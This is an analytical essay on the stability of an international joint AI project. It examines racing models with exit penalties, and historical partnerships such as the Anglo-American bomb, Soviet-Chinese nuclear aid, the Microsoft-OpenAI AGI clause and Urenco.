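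The proof requires that each firm sees the other stop at once, that stopping is permanent, and that stopping removes the danger. The last two conditions fit a joint project poorly. A country that left the project and then halted its own work could resume it, and a dangerous system would still exist after work on it ended. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge both problems. If firms can resume, they may race past the threshold, although the threat of resuming could also help them stop earlier. If existing technology stays dangerous, a firm stops only when further progress would make the danger grow quickly enough. A severe risk that doesn't grow therefore gives firms no reason to stop, and firms that already face a high risk have less to lose by adding to it.

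### Slow news and doubtful partners

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm would change on its own) in which both race until disaster strikes, though there are others in which both stop. If the delay is shorter, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each prefers to stop second, so they overshoot the threshold by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

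Slow news alone does little damage in the paper's numerical example. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and the hazard rate is 1 per year, so a race would last a year on average before disaster. With these numbers, racing forever can sustain itself only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two years on average, their formulas give these results for the same example:

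- If each firm sees less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
- Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises.

These thresholds are low only because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless each firm believed there was at least a 38% chance that its rival was rational. A joint project with four members would also need more trust than a pair of firms, since one partner that never stopped would be enough to sustain the danger. If the original 9% threshold applied to the chance that all three of a member's partners would stop, and they decided independently, each partner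 would have to seem at least 44% likely to stop.

Faster news can even make things worse if it is still not fast enough. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 28 months to reach the other, the two can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than 7 months. Better inspection would therefore help a project whose members already trust one another, but small improvements might not help one whose members don't.

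### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the two awkward assumptions. In its model, firms can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research progresses at a fixed speed, slower than a firm's top speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, even during a pause, and that risk tends to rise with the size of the gap.

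The comparison is between a racing strategy and a pacing strategy. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at top speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other advance at the speed of safety research. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may extend its lead for a time, but then normally waits for its rival and safety research to catch up. If the leader is already too far ahead of safety research, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

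Which strategies can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety line exactly as costly as the real one. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The table uses the values from one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

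| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In the lowest region, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for the risk of disaster. In the highest region, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In the middle region, both firms do better by pacing together, but each will pace only if it trusts the other to do the same. At an effective hazard of 0.9, for example, pacing together from a level start is worth 0.40, and racing together is worth 0.345. But if a firm is slightly ahead of a rival committed to racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth only 0.340, so the firm races too.

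Threats help in the middle region, where firms can agree to pace, and to race forever if anyone breaks the agreement. They don't help in the lowest region, because both firms prefer racing to pacing there, so a race wouldn't punish them. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it ran at 90% of top speed, the limits in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model internally and releasing it, when rivals can first see it. A firm that races in secret for six months, with safety research at half its speed, builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival can race in response but can't undo the lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about seven months, and with a hazard of 0.6, about one month. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. The firms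 in this example are extremely impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at 5% of one today, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact lags.

As a remedy, they suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each firm to report on unreleased models. Members of a joint project could already see the project's models, but as in Gan's model of a pause, they would still have to find a partner's secret program in time.

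### Two kinds of game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a much simpler model for RAND, the American research organisation. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents the extra danger. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate, if

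(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, restraint by both is an equilibrium, but so is acceleration by both. For example, if A − B is 100 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 30. A shared cost of 10 then leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 40 gives each a reason to cooperate if it expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a course and keep to it over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Restraint can then survive a prisoner's dilemma if it yields more than acceleration until AGI arrives, perhaps through trade or sales of current AI. With a shared cost of 10 and a 5% chance of AGI in each round, restraint has to yield only about 1 more per round. With a 50% chance, it has to yield 20 more. They leave the case where the chance changes over time to future work, but the comparison suggests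 that the everyday benefits of cooperation do less to sustain restraint as AGI gets closer. If the shared cost is 40, the effect reverses and an imminent AGI strengthens restraint. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and likewise finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

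Unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, universal racing is always an equilibrium in RAND's. Once one country accelerates, both face the full risk of disaster, so the other adds no danger by accelerating too. RAND also assumes that both countries judge the danger alike, but partners in a project might not.

### How much fear would be enough?

All these models describe rivals that can slow down. A member of a joint project faces a different choice, because leaving could bring it the whole prize at once. Suppose that in the running example, where sole possession is worth 100 and a partner's share 25, leaving adds a probability h of disaster, and disaster would cost the leaver H. Fear alone then keeps a member in the project if

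h > (100q − 25)/(100q + H)

where q is again its chance of finishing alone. The table shows the smallest added risk that is enough, with and without the penalty of 30.

| Cost of disaster (H) | Six months left, no penalty | Six months left, penalty of 30 | At completion, no penalty | At completion, penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the prize is lost) | 59% | 9% | 75% | 45% |
| 100 | 22% | 3.5% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
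| 900 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 4.5% |

Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, as in the first row, and on that basis a member would accept a 75% chance of disaster on the last day. If it thought disaster was nine times as bad as sole possession was good, it would accept only a 7.5% chance. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold of 10% for the same ratio. The threshold is lower here because a loyal member gets a share of the technology, while the countries in the post get nothing from a pause.

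Some experts' estimates are in this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance, and it assumes a 15% risk for a country that races. But such figures mostly describe the danger of building the technology at all. A joint project would run some of that danger too, so a member is deterred only by the extra risk that leaving would add.

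That extra risk may well shrink towards the end of the project, just as the amount needed to deter members from leaving grows. A member that left with two years of work ahead would have to do much of the dangerous research alone and in a hurry. One that left with a finished and tested system might add little danger, unless its former partners responded by rushing out something more powerful. The extra risk could instead grow towards the end if the last steps are by far the most dangerous, as they are in *Racing to Ruin*.

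### Members that fear would not hold

A government that believes the technology is safe sets h at zero, so the severity of a possible disaster doesn't affect its decision. Fear also has little effect if the government expects others to suffer most of the harm. Extinction would kill everyone, but a financial collapse or a biological attack might hurt some countries much more than others. Abraham and colleagues note that a country able to push such risks onto others might choose differently.

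In a model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint can also fail when rivals differ in strength. A leader that is well ahead may fear disaster enough to pause, while its weaker rival races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, as former partners might be.

A more basic objection is that fear stops working once a member expects someone else to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are about to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that it is safe, V its value, D the cost of disaster to each player, and I the cost of deployment. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the two payoffs are

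first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term, D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. In Tan's view, RAND's model describes countries before a race has begun, while the players in his own model assume their opponent accelerates.

The cancellation depends on that assumption. While a project is holding together, a loyal member expects its share of the prize and its loyalty helps prevent a race, so its choice affects the danger it faces. But if it believes a partner is about to leave, it expects a race whatever it does, and Tan's reasoning applies. Fear of disaster would then not slow the unravelling described earlier. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, because a player guaranteed half of it gains nothing by going first. A joint project promises its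 members a share, but the remedy would work only if a country that left and won still kept that promise.

Fear can even push a member out if it thinks itself the safer developer. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". A player that gives its own system a better chance of being safe than its rival's gains an extra

D × (π of its own system − π of the rival's)

by going first. Suppose disaster would cost a member 900, and the member puts the chance of disaster at 15% under the project but 5% under its own control. If it were sure to finish first, leaving would be worth an extra 90, almost as much as the prize itself. With six months left and a 61% chance of finishing first, the premium would still be about 55. The more such a member fears disaster, the more it wants to leave.

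In Forethought's plan, the United States is the member most likely to act on this belief. Its majority on ordinary safety questions would give it less reason to do so. But its partners could block changes to the contractor or to the limits on the AI's values, and an American government might then conclude that staying in the project was more dangerous than going alone.

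## How did earlier joint projects fare as they neared success?

The closest historical evidence on how a joint AI project might end comes from earlier partnerships on powerful technologies. Three of the cases below are government nuclear programs, and one is a contract between two AI companies. In each case it helps to know what the partners stood to gain, which of them could finish alone, what a partner would lose by leaving, and whether approaching success caused the break.

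### Britain, America and the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is probably the closest any joint project has come to a decisive strategic advantage. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949.

Britain and the United States each lost interest in sharing atomic bomb research when it thought it was ahead. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain responded coolly when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, because its scientists had already worked out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he didn't want to depend on even a trusted neighbour for one. A year later, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for a pilot plant, the American program had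 grown into the Manhattan Project, and the Americans were now reluctant to let the British in.

The Quebec Agreement ended the standoff in August 1943. Neither country could use the bomb against others, or tell others about it, without its partner's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Researchers working on the same problems would share their results fully, but the countries would share knowledge of how to build and run large plants only by special arrangement. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war. The agreement set no end date or terms for withdrawal.

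In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further, signing a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, that promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, neither country could leave without the other's permission. But according to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the memorandum. After he died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out.

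By 1943 the United States could probably have finished the bomb alone, yet it kept Britain in the project until the bomb worked. The two countries were fighting the same war, and British scientists could help finish the bomb sooner. Expelling Britain early would also have gained the United States little, because the Quebec Agreement already gave it control of the plants and any commercial benefits.

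Atomic cooperation between the United States and Britain broke down soon after their wartime project succeeded. According to Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, the Americans told Britain when the war ended that they would stop supplying information until the two sides had made new arrangements. His account appears in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report held by Papers Past. In November 1945 Attlee, President Truman and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then wanted help with reactors for making plutonium, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him when he signed that it meant more.

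The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, wrote the break into law. It restricted civilian as well as military information, and the penalties for passing it on included death.

Congress passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. It learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In 1948 Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that its members now knew the American position on this cooperation, "as was not formerly the case". Churchill showed Senator McMahon the agreement only on 8 January 1952, as he told Parliament two years later (Hansard, 1954). An online article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, quotes McMahon as telling Churchill that there would have been no such Act if Congress had seen the agreement.

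McMahon may have been right about the Act, but the Americans had stopped sharing information before Congress voted. In April 1946 British negotiators were already complaining that cooperation was neither full nor effective. Congress's ignorance therefore better explains why the law made no exception for Britain than why the sharing stopped.

Fear of spies is also a weak explanation for why the Americans first halted the exchange, because news of a Soviet spy network in Canada broke months later, in February 1946. Congress was then working on the bill, and a section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Espionage did more damage in February 1950, when the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British program who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, ended what little chance remained of a joint program.

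American officials also had reasons unrelated to spying. They worried that plutonium reactors in Britain would be vulnerable in a future war, and that a new agreement might upset United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy. Even so, the end of the war seems to be the main cause of the first halt. But it removed the common enemy at almost the same time as the bomb's completion removed the need for British help, so the two effects can't be separated.

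Leaving did hurt the United States, because Britain had a claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Britain built up a stockpile it couldn't yet use, while the American program ran short. The United States recovered most of this uranium through economic pressure. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a discussion of the problem with two senators in November 1947. One of them, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if it did not accept American aims, which included ending Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Two months later Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement and most of its claim to new uranium. In return it got technical exchanges in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted.

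A weaker partner's control of a scarce material was therefore useful, but not enough to restore the original bargain, because a country that was importing food and borrowing dollars could hardly keep up an embargo against its main creditor.

Exclusion delayed Britain's bomb but did not prevent it. The British government secretly began its own weapons program in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Full cooperation resumed in 1958. By then the United States had less of a lead to protect, because Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and a new reason to want help, because the Soviet Sputnik satellites had made Americans feel vulnerable.

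### Soviet aid to China

The Soviet Union, China's first nuclear partner, already had nuclear weapons, so it had no need to race China to the bomb. But it stood to lose its advantage over an ally.

On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union signed an accord promising China a prototype atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Soviet engineers also helped with the plants China would need, including one at Lanzhou to enrich uranium (increase its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had political reasons to help. He had recently survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and he wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of the world's communist parties that November.

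On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over the prototype. Its letter cited its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the bomb was packed and ready to send when his government decided to keep it. In July 1960 the Soviet Union announced that it was recalling its experts from China, about 1,390 people by the Chinese government's count.

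The timing of the 1959 refusal fits the idea that success made sharing less attractive. The Soviet promise had been easy to make in 1957, but keeping it would now put a bomb on Chinese soil. Relations had also worsened for other reasons. In 1958 Mao angrily rejected Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a long-wave radio station in China, which he saw as attempts to control his country. A few weeks later, Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan, risking a war with the United States that could have drawn in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev therefore had reason to doubt how Mao would behave with a bomb, and the test-ban talks made him warier of being caught supplying one.

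Moscow's recall of its experts from China is weaker evidence that partners defect as a project nears success. By mid-1960 the two communist parties were openly quarrelling over doctrine, and Moscow withdrew engineers in ordinary industries as well as nuclear experts. A government that wanted only to prevent a Chinese bomb could have left those engineers in place.

The Soviet Union faced no agreed penalty for breaking the accord, though the quarrel helped end its alliance with China. It also couldn't take back what it had already taught. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant, and China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the refusal. China had named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

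In a joint AI project, the closest parallel would be a leading member that stopped supplying its partners with chips or model weights as those partners became able to use them independently. The leading member might never give notice or formally leave.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI's original contract specified when the main bargain of their partnership would end. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences would fund the work on AGI itself. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of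 AGI was just revealed* (2026).

According to two accounts, Microsoft accepted the clause as a distant concession in return for something it wanted immediately. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports, however, that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

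The companies changed the clause several times as the technology advanced.

| Terms | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What would then change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | No rights to technology after AGI |
| 2023 addition | OpenAI's board, using a profit test whose method Microsoft had to approve | Exclusive rights would end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with confirmation by an independent panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to confidential research methods would end, but rights to models and products would last through 2032 |
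| April 2026 | Nobody, under the announced terms | Nothing, under the announced terms |

The 2023 addition, made when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, introduced the idea of "sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board could declare it once the technology was capable of earning the maximum profits promised to investors. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time, and OpenAI would not have to earn the money first. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that put the earliest investors' combined maximum at about $100 billion.

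As AGI began to look possible, the clause became a threat to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) describes it as a way OpenAI might end or change Microsoft's rights, and reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI. Some OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The value of the clause depended heavily on how likely AGI seemed. If Microsoft would lose 100 units of value along with its rights, its expected loss from the clause is 1 unit when the chance of AGI during the contract is 1%, and 30 units when the chance is 30%.

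Neither company could easily have built AGI alone. OpenAI had the researchers but relied on Microsoft's money and computing power, while the contract reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. Each also needed something from the other in 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI was reached.

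OpenAI and Microsoft traded concessions in the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. It obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, and permission to pursue AGI alone or with others. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone declared it, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services but no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing.

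Under the agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI, but its rights to model weights would continue. OpenAI was apparently more willing to share finished models for several more years than to share the knowledge of how to build the next one.

These terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced another revision. Its payments to Microsoft would continue at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products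 through any cloud provider. Microsoft published the same terms. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, which seems right, since the announced terms now depend on dates and sums of money.

The approach of AGI probably explains why Microsoft wanted rights that would continue after AGI was reached. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in court in May 2026 that the early agreements gave the company no interest in post-AGI technology and that the 2025 restructuring added one, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports. Ordinary business motives explain more of the April revision than AGI does. OpenAI wanted to sell through Microsoft's competitors, and its fast growth made a cap on its payments very valuable. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the cap at $38 billion and the saving at an estimated $97 billion.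 OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and more predictable terms.

The partnership loosened but did not end. Microsoft released three models of its own about six months after the October agreement, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*, and introduced seven more at its developer conference later in the spring. Microsoft remained OpenAI's main cloud provider and a large shareholder. No court decided whether a declaration of AGI would stand, because the companies settled the matter first.

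They could settle it partly because, as companies, they could compensate each other with shares, cloud contracts and cash, and rely on courts to enforce the result. Governments could also renegotiate before a joint project reached AGI, but no court could easily make a great power honour the new agreement.

### Urenco, which stayed together

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to enrich uranium together with gas centrifuges, machines that separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Their company, Urenco, still exists. Its technology is valuable and dangerous because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also be set up to make material for bombs.

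All three countries in Urenco had centrifuge programs before they joined, so each might have continued alone. They cooperated to share the cost and to depend less on American fuel. Success came gradually, with the first plants in Britain and the Netherlands beginning commercial work in the 1970s and Germany's following in the 1980s. Urenco later opened one in the United States. A member that left would never have gained control of the whole market, because the Americans, the Soviets and the French were enriching uranium too.

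Urenco resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, because it earns money every year and a member that left would give up its share of future earnings while its partners could carry on without it. A West German or Dutch government that left to make weapons would also have broken its commitments under the NPT and alarmed its allies. The Treaty of Almelo forbids using the venture to help a non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons, and a joint committee of the three governments supervises the venture.

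In the late 1970s, Urenco's members disagreed over supplying nuclear fuel to Brazil, which had not joined the NPT. The Dutch parliament objected, while Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The governments settled the dispute within the partnership. None of them had much reason to break it up over exports, because no single prize was close at hand.

Urenco was less successful at keeping its secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment program. A joint project can lose its most important knowledge through one employee even if all its members stay in it.

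### How much four cases can prove

None of these partners left shortly before completion to finish alone. The United States shut Britain out afterwards, the Soviet Union already had the bomb, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract, and Urenco's members stayed. These cases are better evidence of a related danger, that the stronger partner will change the terms once it needs the others less. Forethought's plan might face that danger in its last months.

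The cases are also a poor guide to how often such breaks happen. Historians have written a great deal about the atomic bomb because it mattered so much, and much less about joint projects that ended quietly or never got far. A fairer test would compare how often members left at each stage across all joint projects that pursued a large prize, including those that failed early. Even so, few of those projects would have pursued a prize comparable to transformative AI.

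Four cases are too few to isolate one cause. Success coincided with peace in 1945 and with a quarrel between allies in 1959, and OpenAI needed more capital and more cloud providers as its models grew. Timing can rule out some explanations. The spy scandals, for example, came after the first American halt, so they can't have caused it. But there is no way to test what would have happened in 1945 if the war had continued.

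The timescales also differ. Britain tested its own bomb about seven years after the Americans cut it off, and China tested one five years after the Soviet Union did the same. Both could survive the wait because their former partners did not use the bomb against them. A country left out of a joint AI project might have only months before its former partner pulled far ahead, though it would probably start with much more of the finished technology.

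The four cases provide the least evidence about exit penalties. Neither the Quebec Agreement nor the Hyde Park memorandum set a penalty for leaving, though the memorandum required joint consent to end the collaboration. No partner in these cases had to weigh a large penalty, agreed in advance, against the gain from leaving just before the work was done.

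## Can an exit penalty fixed in advance be large enough?

With so little historical evidence about exit penalties, the case for fixing one in advance rests mainly on theory. The requirement is easy to state. On every date until the project is finished, the penalty a member expects to pay must be at least as large as its exit gain:

chance of paying × size of the penalty ≥ exit gain

In the running example, the exit gain is 100q − 25, which peaks at 75 on the day of completion, when q reaches 1. A penalty of 75 is therefore enough on every date if every leaver is certain to incur it. In practice it should be slightly higher, because at exactly 75 a member would be indifferent on the last day. The members could write this penalty into the treaty at the start and never change it. It would be far larger than necessary in the early years, but the excess would do no harm if nobody incurred the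 penalty.

A fixed penalty can work if the prize has an upper limit, the members estimate that limit correctly, and they are sure to collect the penalty. They also need some confidence that their partners will stay. If a member was sure that a partner was about to leave and shut it out, staying would be worth nothing and leaving first would be worth 100q − 75, which is positive during the last three and a half months. A penalty of 100 would remove even this reason to leave.

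### Unequal shares

A member that leaves on the last day and wins gets the whole prize instead of its own share, so it gains the shares of all the others. One of four equal partners would gain 75% of the prize. The United States, which would hold 52% under Forethought's plan, would gain only 48%. The other eight founders would hold just under 2% each on average, so one of them would gain about 98% if it could somehow finish alone.

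If a minor partner had the same chance of finishing alone as the United States, deterring it would therefore take a penalty about twice as large. In practice a small country has almost no chance of finishing alone, so it may need no penalty at all. A single penalty for every member would have to be large enough to deter the rare small partner that had stolen the weights and found enough computers to use them.

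The exit gain already subtracts the value of staying, which is what the leaver's own equity is worth, so including the loss of that equity in the penalty would count it twice. If the American side lost its 52% by leaving, the penalty would still have to offset the other 48%.

Forfeiture does matter if the treaty would otherwise let a leaver keep its shares. In the running example, suppose the remaining members finish whenever the leaver fails, and still pay it 25. The leaver is then insured against failure, and this insurance is worth 25 × (1 − q), or 9.8 with six months left. A forfeiture clause removes the insurance, but by the last day the insurance is worth nothing anyway.

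### When the prize is larger than expected

If the prize turns out to be 200 instead of 100, the gain from leaving doubles on every date, and a penalty of 75 that is certain to be imposed stops deterring exit about 5.6 months before completion. The members would have needed a penalty of 150.

Setting the penalty by the average estimate doesn't solve this. Suppose the members think, when they sign, that the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200. The average is 150, which suggests a penalty of 112.5. If the prize turns out to be 200, that penalty stops being large enough two and a half months before completion. To be safe, the penalty has to be set for the largest prize any member might come to believe in, even wrongly. If nobody can say how large that might be, no fixed sum is certain to be enough.

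### When the winner refuses to pay

It is harder to defend the assumption that every country that leaves will incur the penalty. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2025) sets two tests for enforcement among sovereign states. The penalty must be large enough to deter, and the threat to impose it must be credible. A country that left a joint project and won the race to transformative AI might be too powerful for its former partners to penalize.

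Suppose they can collect only if the leaver fails. The expected penalty is then (1 − q) times its nominal size, and the nominal size needed is

(100q − 25)/(1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the top of this fraction approaches 75 and the bottom approaches zero, so the result grows without limit.

| Time left when the member leaves | Penalty needed if every leaver pays | Penalty needed if only failed leavers pay |
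|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| 6 months | 35.7 | 90.6 |
| 3 months | 52.9 | 239 |
| 1 month | 67.0 | 838 |
| 1 week | 73.1 | about 3,840 |
| At completion | 75 | No amount is enough |

A nominal penalty of 75 now stops deterring exit 6.7 months before completion. A penalty of 300 does so 2.5 months before, and one of 1,000 about 26 days before. Raising the penalty from 75 to 1,000 therefore protects the project for less than six extra months.

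The larger figures are also unrealistic. A penalty of 1,000 is ten times the whole prize, and a country that had left and failed could hardly pay it. Lawyers and economists call a version of this the judgment-proof problem. Someone who might cause more harm than they can pay for has no reason to fear the part of a judgment that exceeds their assets. A country that left and succeeded may also escape the penalty, by being too strong for the other members to make it pay.

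Large penalties also endanger loyal members if anyone can trigger them by mistake. With a penalty of 1,000 and a 2.5% chance of wrongful punishment, a loyal member loses 25 on average, the entire value of its share.

A penalty fixed in advance could be large enough if the partners had even a modest chance of collecting it from a member who leaves and wins. With a one-in-four chance, a penalty of 300 is enough on every date, because 300 × 0.25 is 75. With a one-in-ten chance, they need 750. The members might therefore do better to work on keeping some way to collect from a winner than on negotiating a larger penalty.

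The partners also have to be able to agree to use that hold, and Forethought's draft treaty would let the United States veto its own punishment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Patell and Guest discuss as a precedent for automatic penalties, had a different voting rule. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If a joint project's penalty applied automatically unless two-thirds of the votes went to cancelling it, the United States could not stop it with 52% of the votes, though the partners would still have to collect the penalty.

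### Promises by a country that expects to dominate

*Demonstrating Restraint* contains the fullest analysis of why penalties lose their force as AI becomes powerful, though its scenario differs slightly from a joint project. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is on course to gain a decisive strategic advantage on its own and that frightened adversaries are considering a preventive war. They ask how the United States could convince those adversaries that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival.

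The main difficulty they raise is the "power shift problem". A promise has to bind a country after it has the technology, but its record and incentives today are those of a much weaker country. If AI brings very rapid growth, sums that look enormous now may later seem trivial. For example, a fine set at one year's national income would equal only a month's income once the country's economy had grown twelvefold.

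Damage to a country's reputation may also become a weaker deterrent. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States gained by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country may no longer need anything from them. Patell and Guest still expect reputation to matter somewhat, since a country might prefer prosperity and respect to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that it would be enough by itself to deter defection.

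They then compare four kinds of costly signal, which are actions or commitments that a government uses to make its word believable. The classification comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which sorts signals by when the government bears the cost and whether its later behaviour affects the amount. Each kind has a counterpart in a joint project.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover it? | Counterpart in a joint project |
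|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A fine on a member that leaves |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Money already spent on data centres |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Bills a member owes whether it stays or goes |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | A deposit that loyal members get back |

Money that a member has already spent, or will owe in any case, gives it no reason to stay in the project. A government that has put half a trillion dollars into shared data centres has shown that it values the technology, but that money is gone whether it stays or leaves. The Intelsat exit payment was mostly money of this kind, since it covered existing bills.

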